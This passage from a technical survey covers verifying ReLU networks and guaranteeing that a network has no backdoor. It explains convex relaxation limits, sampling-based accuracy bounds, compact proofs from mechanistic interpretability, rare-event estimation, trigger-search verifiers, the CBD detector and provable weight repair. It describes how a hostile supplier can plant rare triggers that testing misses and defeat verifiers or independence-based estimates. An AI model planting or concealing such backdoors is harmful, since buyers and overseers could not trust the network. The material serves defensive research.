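Two other changes to the question make it harder. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying a network in the rounded arithmetic of real computers is PSPACE-complete for properties written as formulas about bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP. Wurm also considers small unknown changes to the weights, such as those caused by faulty memory. The question then involves products of unknown numbers and becomes as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. This is true even for a network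 with no ReLUs, which is easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

### What relaxations cannot capture

The theorems so far concern running time and depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Relaxations also have limits that require no such assumptions and hold however long the computer runs.

In the two-neuron example, where y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 even when solved exactly, although the true maximum is 2. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this looseness matters in practice. They put the existing verifiers based on linear programs into one framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds it allows for ReLU networks. On digit and CIFAR classifiers, these bounds closed little of the gap between what attacks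 could break and what the fast verifiers could prove. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The barrier applies to methods that relate a ReLU's output only to the weighted sum going into it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with inequalities that use the neuron's separate inputs. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

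Adding these inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact bound. Each inequality still involves only one neuron, but it keeps information about x₂ that the triangle relaxation discards.

A loose bound might also result from the particular network, since many different networks compute the same function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Among piecewise-linear functions of one variable, every monotone function has such a network for intervals, and every monotone or convex function has one for the triangle relaxation.

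With two variables, the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as max(x, y). The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Provably, no finite ReLU network for this function lets the triangle relaxation give exact bounds in general.

Interval training can still work, because a robustness proof does not need exact bounds. The theorem may help explain why networks trained this way lose clean accuracy, though it doesn't establish that.

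Multi-neuron relaxations, which treat several neurons together, are tighter but still incomplete. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this even for the tightest relaxation that handles each layer separately. In its example, the first layer of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), the point halfway between them. Because the relaxation is convex, it must include (1, 1) as well. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but has a minimum of 1 over the points the first layer can output. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 when the true minimum is 1.

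Mao and colleagues show that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that treating any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem. They also give two solutions. The first is to add neurons that pass on the missing information without changing the network's function, which can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact. Single-neuron relaxations cannot be made complete this way, as the max example shows. The second is to divide the inputs into smaller convex regions and bound each one separately, as complete verifiers that branch on the inputs already do.

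### Why many real networks are still easy to verify

A hardness theorem shows that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but not how common those networks are. The best verifiers solve most of the competition's problems.

Even a large network can be easy to verify if few of its neurons are unstable around the input. But the 3-SAT network has an unstable neuron for every variable, so the verifier may have to try many combinations before it finds a solution or shows that none exists.

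Certified training makes networks easier to verify. α,β-CROWN can decide robustness for most test images on CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, but it certifies almost none for similar networks trained only against attacks. The difficulty of verification can therefore depend far more on the training method than one would expect from the worst-case theorems.

This is less reassuring if the supplier is hostile. An honest developer can train a network to be verifiable, but an attacker can look for one on which the buyer's verifier runs out of time. The buyer can reject every network that the verifier cannot finish checking, but this would also exclude many accurate networks from honest developers.

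## Accuracy guarantees over a whole distribution

A robustness certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input. A buyer may care more about the network's accuracy on the inputs it will receive in use. To state a guarantee about these inputs, we treat them as random draws from a probability distribution, such as that of the handwritten digits reaching a sorting office. Accuracy is then the probability that the network classifies a random draw correctly. Certified accuracy, by contrast, is the proportion of predictions proved in one fixed test set.

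### What a held-out test can rule out

The simplest guarantee comes from testing the network on fresh images. Suppose it classifies 10,000 images drawn independently from the distribution without error. If its true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.0003 and less for any higher p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.0003. This guarantee holds for a network of any size, however its supplier trained it.

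Suppose the network has a backdoor, and that inputs with the trigger have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the test distribution. This is a realistic figure for the 3 × 3 white square. If the nine corner pixels took independent random shades, all nine would be within 5% of pure white with probability 0.05⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹². In real digit images the corner is nearly always black, so the true probability is probably lower.

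The chance that 10,000 test images include the trigger is then one in a hundred million. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester would need about three trillion images. A better statistical method would not help, because the backdoor adds at most 10⁻¹² to the error rate. Even a proof that the error rate is below one in a billion would not rule out the backdoor. The attacker, however, can add the square to an image deliberately.

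The same test works well on a known trigger. A buyer can stamp the square on 10,000 images of other digits, and if the network classifies none of them as 0, the attack success rate is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. But the buyer usually doesn't know the trigger.

### Average error and uniform error

One could instead require a small error on every input. For a network that outputs a number, the uniform error is the largest distance between its output and the correct value over the input range. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its uniform error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

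Their main theorem concerns how many samples a learner needs to guarantee a small uniform error. The setting is generous to the learner. The unknown function is itself a ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of at most 3d neurons, and no weight or bias larger than c. The learner knows all this, receives exact values, may choose each sample point after seeing the earlier answers, and has unlimited computing time. To guarantee a uniform error of at most 1/1024 for every such network, it still needs at least

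2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L − 2))

samples. With 15 inputs, 7 layers and weights of up to 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error has to be small, a number of samples polynomial in d is enough. Unlike the hardness theorems for verification, the result does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

The formula's result depends heavily on the limit on the weights. In the same example, it still gives about 10⁵⁵ samples for weights of up to 0.2, but less than one sample for weights of up to 0.05, which is no restriction.

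### A bump between the samples

The proof relies on the fact that a small ReLU network can be zero almost everywhere and have a narrow bump somewhere. With one input, three neurons are enough:

t(x) = ReLU(10x − 2) − 2·ReLU(10x − 3) + ReLU(10x − 4).

This is 0 up to x = 0.2, rises to 1 at 0.3, falls back to 0 at 0.4 and stays there. With d inputs, we can build one such tent tᵢ for each input, then output ReLU(t₁ + … + t_d − (d − 1)). The result is 1 where all the tents peak, and 0 wherever even one of them is 0. The bump therefore lies inside a cube with sides of 0.2.

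With 15 inputs, the input range holds 5¹⁵ cubes of this size, or about 30 billion. A billion samples leave at least 29 billion of them empty. If the unknown function has its bump in an empty cube, every sample is 0, just as it would be if the function were zero everywhere. The learner must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half the height of the bump. Choosing the points at random doesn't help, since most cubes still stay empty. Most of the technical work in the proof is in making the bump as high as possible without exceeding the limit on the weights.

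This is a worst-case result, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. They saw something similar in experiments with randomly generated target networks. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was roughly ten times the average because the target had spikes between the sample points. They also note that the bound may not apply to a learner that knows more about the target, for instance that a polynomial approximates it well.

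Berner and colleagues liken the effect to adversarial examples and do not discuss backdoors, so comparing it to a trigger is an inference. The inference seems fair for a tester with black-box access, who cannot distinguish a network from a copy with a bump added where no query landed. However, the bump occupies a small cube, whereas the white square fixes nine pixels and leaves the other 775 free. The argument also doesn't apply to a tester who can read the weights, since that tester could find the neurons that make the bump.

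### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Researchers can sometimes use a network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy without running every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that computes a number from the weights, and prove that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Such a program could run the network on every possible input and return the exact accuracy, but this takes too long on anything large. To save computation, the researchers first work out which algorithm the network has learned, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability.

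They tested the idea on 151 networks with about 8,300 weights each, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These are transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a single attention layer and no ReLUs. The attention layer takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. After training, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest usually dominates the average and the network copies it to the output.

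Because the layer takes an average, a proof only needs to check certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the simple sequences related to a given input, it is right on that input too. Shorter proofs also group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
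|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with terms bounded separately | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

Checking simple sequences takes about a four-millionth of the computation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But that loss corresponds to roughly 790,000 inputs for which the proof gives no guarantee, and any one of them would be enough for a backdoor.

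The last two rows differ by a small algebraic trick. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of a sum such as y + (−y), with y between 0 and 1. The sum is always 0, but minimising each term separately gives a total of −1, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Interval bounds are loose for much the same reason. The trick avoids this loss by moving the part that depends on y from one term into the other before minimising.

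A harder problem is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. They can replace each weight matrix with a simple approximation plus a small error. Without an explanation of how these errors combine, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

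### ReLU layers that do arithmetic

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extend the method to a layer of 512 ReLUs. Their network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It represents numbers as angles on a circle. If θ is the angle for the true sum and γ the angle for a candidate answer, a neuron with phase φ contributes roughly

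ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ)

to the candidate's score. The integral of this over all phases is ⅔ cos(θ − γ), which is highest when the candidate is correct. The layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles, one per neuron.

This explanation gives an error bound that covers every input and takes one pass through the neurons to compute. Once the linear part of the ReLU is split off, the curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the curve. The bound is the sum of these limits. For the four frequencies the network uses, the bound on the relative error is between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation is not vacuous, but the bound covers only part of the layer's output and does not prove any level of accuracy.

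Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtain accuracy bounds for ReLU networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks have one hidden layer and combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The researchers build an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the real network works. Because the idealised network is symmetric, a single evaluation gives its margin on every input. They then bound how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must be correct.

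On 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for roughly half. Running every input showed an average accuracy of 100%, so the missing guarantees came from gaps in the explanation, not errors in the networks.

All these networks have so few possible inputs that one can try them all. Such proofs are not yet feasible for larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in all layers of a network with one shared list of features. The error bound for each layer is the previous layer's bound times a Lipschitz constant, plus a new error, so it grows quickly with depth. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds within single layers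 but none for the whole model. In a backdoored copy of the model, features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, which might help detect backdoors but gives no guarantee. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes compact proofs as limited to small models.

### Estimates computed from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid compounding noise might be to consider the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has since pursued this approach, hoping to predict rare but catastrophic behaviour that a network never shows in training.

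For the two-neuron network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), one can compute the average output without sampling. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, each ReLU receives a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so each ReLU averages 1/√π and y averages exactly 2/√π, or about 1.13.

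In a deeper network, the values after the first ReLUs are no longer normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that tracks an approximate distribution from layer to layer. The method describes this distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, variances, covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking more of these terms gives better estimates in wide networks but takes more computation.

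They studied fully connected networks with random weights. On ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, their best methods matched the accuracy of random sampling with around a thousandth of the computation for two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

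The advantage is greatest for rare events. In one test, the method estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it beat the alternatives down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling is worse than guessing zero at such probabilities. A trigger with probability 10⁻¹² is about 20,000 times rarer than an event with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸.

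These are estimates, not proofs about a particular network. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights, but for polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU. They expect it to extend to ReLU. Even then, it would imply only that the estimate is good for most random networks, and a trained network's weights are not random, especially if it has a backdoor.

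ARC acknowledges this limit in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explaining that training can make particular higher-order terms important and that the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters. ARC thinks even matching the accuracy of sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough.

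Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models by combining sampling with information from inside the network. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output, and correcting the estimate for that search, worked better than extrapolating from internal activity. Both methods beat plain sampling. One extrapolation method splits each internal state into two components and recombines components from different inputs, so that a modest sample yields many combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimate, because the components may be dependent even if they are uncorrelated.

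Independence is a risky assumption if the supplier may be hostile. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. But if a backdoor makes the three conditions occur together, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Wu and colleagues expect that handling adversarially chosen networks will require access to the process that selected the weights, and a hostile supplier has reason to conceal that process.

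## Proving that a given network has no trigger, or repairing it

Even an excellent guarantee of average accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, because triggered inputs rarely occur by chance. A proof that rules out backdoors must address triggers specifically. If the buyer has the finished weights, the statement to prove closely resembles local robustness, and many of the same proof techniques apply.

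### Two properties side by side

Let x ⊕ s be the input x with the trigger s stamped on it, and let t be the target label. The buyer also has to write down a family S of triggers to rule out, such as all 3 × 3 stamps in all positions. The two properties are then:

- Local robustness at x\*: every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε has the same label as x\*.
- Backdoor absence: for every trigger s in S, the share of inputs x for which x ⊕ s gets the label t is less than θ.

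The share counts only inputs that the network doesn't already label t.

Patch robustness lies between the two. An input is patch-robust if it keeps its label under every stamp in S. If every input is patch-robust, no stamp changes an input's label to t, so every trigger in S has a success rate of zero and backdoor absence follows. Backdoor absence does not imply patch robustness, as an example with two-pixel images shows.

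Suppose the first pixel, c, is the picture and is either 0 or 1, while the attacker can set the second pixel, s, to anything from 0 to 1. The clean images are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and they are equally common. The network outputs the target label if

ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(c − s) > 0.6,

which means that s and c differ by more than 0.6. When c = 0, the attacker succeeds with any s above 0.6. When c = 1, the attacker needs s below 0.4. Neither image is patch-robust, but no value of s works on both, so no trigger has a success rate above 50%.

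A verifier that checks each image separately finds a successful attack on each, but this doesn't show whether a single s works on both. To prove that none does, it has to analyse two copies of the network together, one per image, with the same s in each copy. For a hundred digit images and a 3 × 3 stamp, it needs a hundred copies that share nine unknown pixels.

### Solving for the stamp

Pham and Sun built a method of this kind for digit classifiers. For each of the 676 positions of a 3 × 3 stamp, they treat the nine stamp pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1 and fix the other 775 pixels at the image's values. DeepPoly bounds then give linear inequalities that every successful stamp must satisfy. These require each neuron to stay within its bounds and the target output to exceed all the others. The method combines the inequalities for K images, which share the nine unknowns, and uses the solver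 Gurobi to check whether any stamp satisfies them all. In the two-pixel example, the combined inequalities are s > 0.6 and s < 0.4.

If the joint list has no solution, no stamp in that position works on all K images, because the relaxation includes everything the real network can compute. If this happens in every position, the program returns "safe" for those K images. If a solution exists, it may be spurious, so the program tries that stamp on the real network and, if the stamp fails, searches numerically for a better one. The program returns "unsafe" if it finds a working stamp and "unknown" otherwise.

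Before calling the solver, the program compares the highest value the target output could reach on each image with the lowest values of the other outputs. A single image on which the target output can't be the highest is enough to rule out a position, and the program then moves on to the next. Adding images can therefore make this step easier.

Pham and Sun tried the method on 51 networks trained on clean digits. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each, and the other six were larger, some with 1,024 neurons per layer. For each network and each of the ten target labels, they took 100 test images, dropped those that the network misclassified or already gave the target label, and looked for a stamp that works on all the rest. In 455 of the 510 cases, including every case for the six larger networks, they proved that no such stamp exists. Checking each small network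 took between 14 seconds and almost six hours on a 16-core machine.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because it only rules out triggers that work on all the images. With 90 images left, for example, a trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of them about 60% of the time.

### From sampled images to a success rate

Pham and Sun repeat the check on many small random samples to cover triggers that sometimes fail. A trigger with success rate θ works on all of K random images with probability at least θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59, so if such a trigger exists, the check can prove five random images safe at most 41% of the time. If it proves them safe much more often, the trigger probably doesn't exist.

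A sequential hypothesis test decides when the evidence is strong enough. Pham and Sun allow an error probability of about 1% in each direction, so "safe" is a statistical conclusion, even though each check is a proof. For a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLUs, the test accepted "safe" after 95 samples for target label 0 and after 188 for label 2. By the test's formula, 95 is the smallest number of samples that can lead it to accept "safe", so the check must have proved all 95 samples safe for label 0 and 133 of the 188 for label 2.

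The same formula gives the minimum for other settings.

| Success rate θ | Images per sample K | Chance that the trigger works on all K | Fewest samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 155 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% | 206 |

Ruling out weaker triggers requires more samples, and each sample involves hundreds of stamp positions. Pham and Sun ran the full test on only six networks, with time limits of two hours for those with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The setting θ = 0.9 and K = 5 worked best. At this setting, the test ruled out triggers for all ten labels in both ReLU networks, but the larger one had only 250 hidden neurons.

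They also trained 45 networks on digits poisoned with a white square in one corner. In 33 of these, the backdoor succeeded at least 80% of the time, and the search recovered the exact white square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. This test favoured the method somewhat, because it used only images on which the planted square worked.

More surprisingly, the method found triggers for labels 2 and 5, with success rates of at least 80%, in a small network trained on clean data. That network used tanh instead of ReLU, but the definition of backdoor absence doesn't rule out accidental triggers in ReLU networks, because it covers a network's behaviour regardless of the cause. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted a backdoor. A failure still matters to the buyer, since an attacker who finds an accidental trigger can use it just as well as a planted one.

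### Searching with existing verifiers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses the general-purpose verifiers Marabou and nnenum to search for triggers. Its program picks one image, one stamp position and one label, then runs the verifier to find pixel values for the stamp that make the network give the image that label. It then tries the stamp on the other images. If the stamp fails on more than k of them, the program excludes those exact pixel values and searches again. If it finds no trigger for k + 1 different images, it reports that the network is free of poisoning, because a trigger with at most k failures would have to work on at least one of them.

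The weak point is the step that forbids values. Ruling out one exact combination of real numbers leaves infinitely many others next to it, so the loop may run until its time limit. As written, the algorithm treats a timeout as if no trigger existed, so the answer "free of poisoning" is a proof only if no search timed out. Sun and colleagues report no such proofs for actual networks.

Reports of a trigger need no such caution, because anyone can check the trigger by stamping it on images. In two poisoned digit classifiers with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, the program found triggers with success rates of about 95 to 97%. Some differed from the planted square in position or shade.

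For networks too large for the verifiers, Sun and colleagues train a small network on the same data, find a trigger in it, and try that trigger on the large one. Triggers from the small digit classifiers worked on 40 to 81% of images in two convolutional networks, the larger of which had 746,000 parameters. This method can find triggers but can't rule them out, since the large network may have triggers that the small one lacks. It also requires the training data, which the buyer of a finished network usually doesn't have.

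Clean networks had triggers here too. One stamp sent 57% of images to label 2 in one clean network and 68% in another. Stamps from the poisoned networks transferred to poisoned convolutional networks, but stamps from the clean networks did not transfer to clean convolutional networks. Transfer might therefore help to tell planted triggers from accidental ones, though with so few networks this is only a hint.

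### Faint triggers shared by all inputs

A trigger can also be a faint pattern that the attacker adds to the whole image. Researchers call a single change δ a universal perturbation if it fools a network on most inputs, whether it comes from a planted backdoor or from a search on a clean network. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on accuracy when the attacker adds the same δ, with bounded l-infinity norm, to every image.

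The method first computes, for each image and each wrong label, a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the perturbation δ. Suppose the bounds for three images are 0.3 − δ, 0.3 + δ and 0.5, where δ is a single number between −0.4 and 0.4. An ordinary certificate treats each image separately, so it must allow for the first two both failing and guarantees only one correct answer in three. But the first fails only if δ is at least 0.3, and the second only if δ is at most −0.3. If all three images share the same δ, these two failures cannot happen together, so at least two of the three answers stay correct.

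For real networks, a mixed-integer program finds the δ that causes the most images to be misclassified. Its 0-or-1 variables represent images and labels instead of neurons, so their number does not grow with the network. The network's size affects only the computation of the linear bounds, which is comparatively fast.

Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from a batch of images to the whole distribution. The program finds the worst δ for the batch, but there is also a worst δ for the distribution, which does not depend on the batch. On the batch, certified accuracy under the program's δ is at most the certified accuracy under that fixed δ, so they need to subtract only ordinary sampling error. By their formula, this is about four percentage points for 1,000 images at 95% confidence.

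A certificate of this kind rules out backdoors with small triggers. If at least 30% of inputs stay correctly classified under every allowed δ, no such δ can make the network assign a wrong label to more than 70% of them. But the certificate does not cover the white square, which changes pixels by up to 1 and is therefore far outside the allowed set.

The two-pixel example shows another way to use the shared trigger. The margin in favour of the correct label is 0.6 − s on the first image and s − 0.4 on the second. These add up to 0.2, so at least one is positive for every s. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) tightens the bounds of several runs together, and can rule out a common perturbation even when ordinary verification fails on every image in the set.

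Earlier verifiers for shared perturbations computed their bounds once, without branching. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) added branch and bound in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Networks can also be trained from the start for the weaker property of robustness to a shared perturbation. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, networks trained this way had higher clean accuracy than networks trained with the usual certified methods, which defend each input against its own worst perturbation.

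### Splitting on the difference between two runs

Properties that involve several runs of one network are called relational. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different relational property, global robustness, which means that for any two inputs in a given region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, the outputs differ by at most δ. The paper's verifier runs two copies of the network and tracks the difference between the two copies of each neuron.

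If a neuron's input is larger by d in one copy than in the other, its ReLU output is larger by an amount between 0 and d. If d is negative, the output difference lies between d and 0. When the sign of d is unknown, a convex relaxation has to cover both cases and becomes loose. Fukuda and colleagues therefore split on the sign of d, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a single neuron is active. The table counts solved problems, and its last two columns show how many more each way of splitting solved after the relaxation.

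| Benchmark | Problems | Relaxation alone | Added by splitting neurons | Added by splitting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Splitting differences did better on four of the five benchmarks. It did worse on CIFAR-10 because of the smallest perturbations, where the differences between the two copies are already small and the unstable neurons cause most of the looseness. Even with the better method for each row, most of the 817 problems remain unsolved. Splitting differences is also incomplete, because individual neurons keep their relaxations after every split.

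Global robustness doesn't imply that a network has no visible trigger. On the image benchmarks, it covers only pairs of inputs that differ by at most 3/256 per pixel and lie close to the same seed image. Fukuda and colleagues did not test their splitting rule on shared triggers. It might also help there, since that problem links copies of the network in a similar way.

### A detector that must raise the alarm

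In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present a backdoor detector and prove that it always raises an alarm when the trigger meets a certain condition.

The detector takes one image from each class, adds Gaussian noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the network gives each label. It averages each label's frequency over the images and keeps the largest average. In a clean network with ten classes, each noisy image mostly keeps its own label, so the largest average is near 1/10. A network with a backdoor gives the target label to the triggered version of every image. If the trigger is small, the network also gives that label to some of the noisy copies, which raises the label's average.

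To choose a threshold, the defender trains clean networks with the suspect network's architecture on a small set of clean images and computes the same value for each. With 100 of these networks and a 5% significance level, the detector flags the suspect network if its value exceeds the 95th smallest of the 100.

Call this threshold τ. Let Δ be the largest l2 change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, and let π be the lowest probability, over those images, that the triggered image still gets the target label after adding noise. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

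Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, as in randomized smoothing.

The proof uses the same Lipschitz bound as smoothing. If q is the probability of the target label under noise, Φ⁻¹(q) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Φ⁻¹(q) is at least Φ⁻¹(π) at the triggered image, and the clean image is at most Δ away, so Φ⁻¹(q) is at least Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ there. By the condition, this is more than Φ⁻¹(τ), so q is above τ at every chosen image, and so is its average over those images.

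For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues use σ = 1.14. With π = 0.95 and a threshold τ of 0.3, the condition covers triggers with an l2 size below about 2.5. The white square on a black part of a colour photograph has an l2 size of 5.2, and would fail the condition even with π = 0.999 and τ = 0.1, the lowest threshold possible with ten classes.

If the detector finds no trigger, that is evidence that the network has none that satisfies the condition on the chosen images. This covers all triggers that are small and survive noise, and the defender doesn't have to specify their shape or position. It isn't a strict proof, because the detector estimates the probabilities from samples.

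Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on faint random patterns with an l2 norm of up to 0.75. With the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet. The results were weaker for a small square like the one in the original BadNets attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 75% of the networks backdoored this way, but the guarantee covered only 25%.

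Those CIFAR-10 figures also come with a measured false-alarm rate of 25%. Xiang and colleagues discarded the top 20% of the reference values as outliers to lower the threshold, which raises their bound on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 24% when there are many reference networks. The bound assumes that the reference networks, which learn from few images, tend to have higher values than clean networks with more training data. This was true in their experiments, but a buyer can't check it without clean networks of the same quality.

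The guarantee does not cover backdoors with several triggers or several target labels, or triggers that stop working under added noise. One attack of this last kind, WaNet, changes each image differently by warping it slightly. Xiang and colleagues reply that a defender can disable WaNet by adding noise to every input and taking a majority vote, which worked on two datasets. The defender has to keep doing this for as long as the network is in use.

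### Repairing the weights

Once somebody has found a trigger, the owner may want to repair the network instead of throwing it away. Further training on clean data often helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the trigger will stop working. Provable repair changes the weights so that the network is guaranteed to give acceptable outputs for specified inputs, or for every input in a specified region.

For example, at (1.3, 0), the two-neuron network from earlier has an output y of 2.6 for label B and a constant output of 2.5 for label A, so it predicts B. Suppose the correct label is A. If we replace the two output weights, both equal to 1, with unknowns v₁ and v₂, the output at this point becomes y = 1.3v₁ + 1.3v₂. This is linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find the smallest change that brings y below 2.5. Lowering both weights to 0.96 would be enough, since it gives y = 2.496.

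The same change repairs the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.3, 1.3) and (1.3, −1.3). No neuron switches on or off within the triangle, so y is affine there and has its maximum at a corner. At the corners, y is 0, 2.496 and 2.496, so every point in the triangle now gets label A.

Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing their weights can switch later neurons on or off. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two versions of the network together. The original weights decide which neurons are active, and the repaired weights compute the values. If the repair changes only one layer, every output is linear in the changed weights, so a linear program can find the smallest repair or prove that no change to that layer is enough. The network's linear pieces also keep their boundaries, so repairing it over a whole region of inputs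 requires checking only the corners of each piece in that region. However, the number of pieces grows so quickly with the region's dimension that this is practical mainly for lines and flat two-dimensional slices of the input space.

Fu and Li's 2022 method keeps the original weights and adds a small network that corrects the output in the linear region around a faulty input. The correction fades quickly outside that region, which limits side effects on other inputs. REGLO, a 2024 method, repairs violations of global robustness. Every such violation provably involves a linear region where the output changes steeply, so REGLO searches for these regions and computes a small weight change that flattens the output there.

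All these methods limit what they change or where. Without such limits, repair means deciding whether some choice of weights makes a property hold for all inputs. Wurm places this problem in a harder complexity class than trigger detection, again because it involves products of unknown numbers.

Suppose the owner knows that the trigger is a white square in the bottom-right corner. They can stamp it on 1,000 images and compute a repair that is guaranteed to give all 1,000 the right labels. For other stamped images, they can only test the repair on a fresh sample. A proof for all stamped images would have to cover a region in which 775 pixels can vary, and that region has far too many corners to check.

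The owner can disable this particular trigger much more simply by setting all the first-layer weights attached to the nine corner pixels to zero (or, in a convolutional network, by blacking out those pixels before the first layer). The output then no longer depends on those pixels, so no stamp confined to them can have any effect, whatever its shades. This changes little for clean digit images, because that corner is nearly always black. But the guarantee covers only those nine pixels, and a trigger one pixel further left might still work.

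### How wide can the trigger family be?

All these guarantees cover only the triggers that someone specified in advance. An attacker who knows that the buyer checks for 3 × 3 stamps can use two stamps, a warped image or a tint instead.

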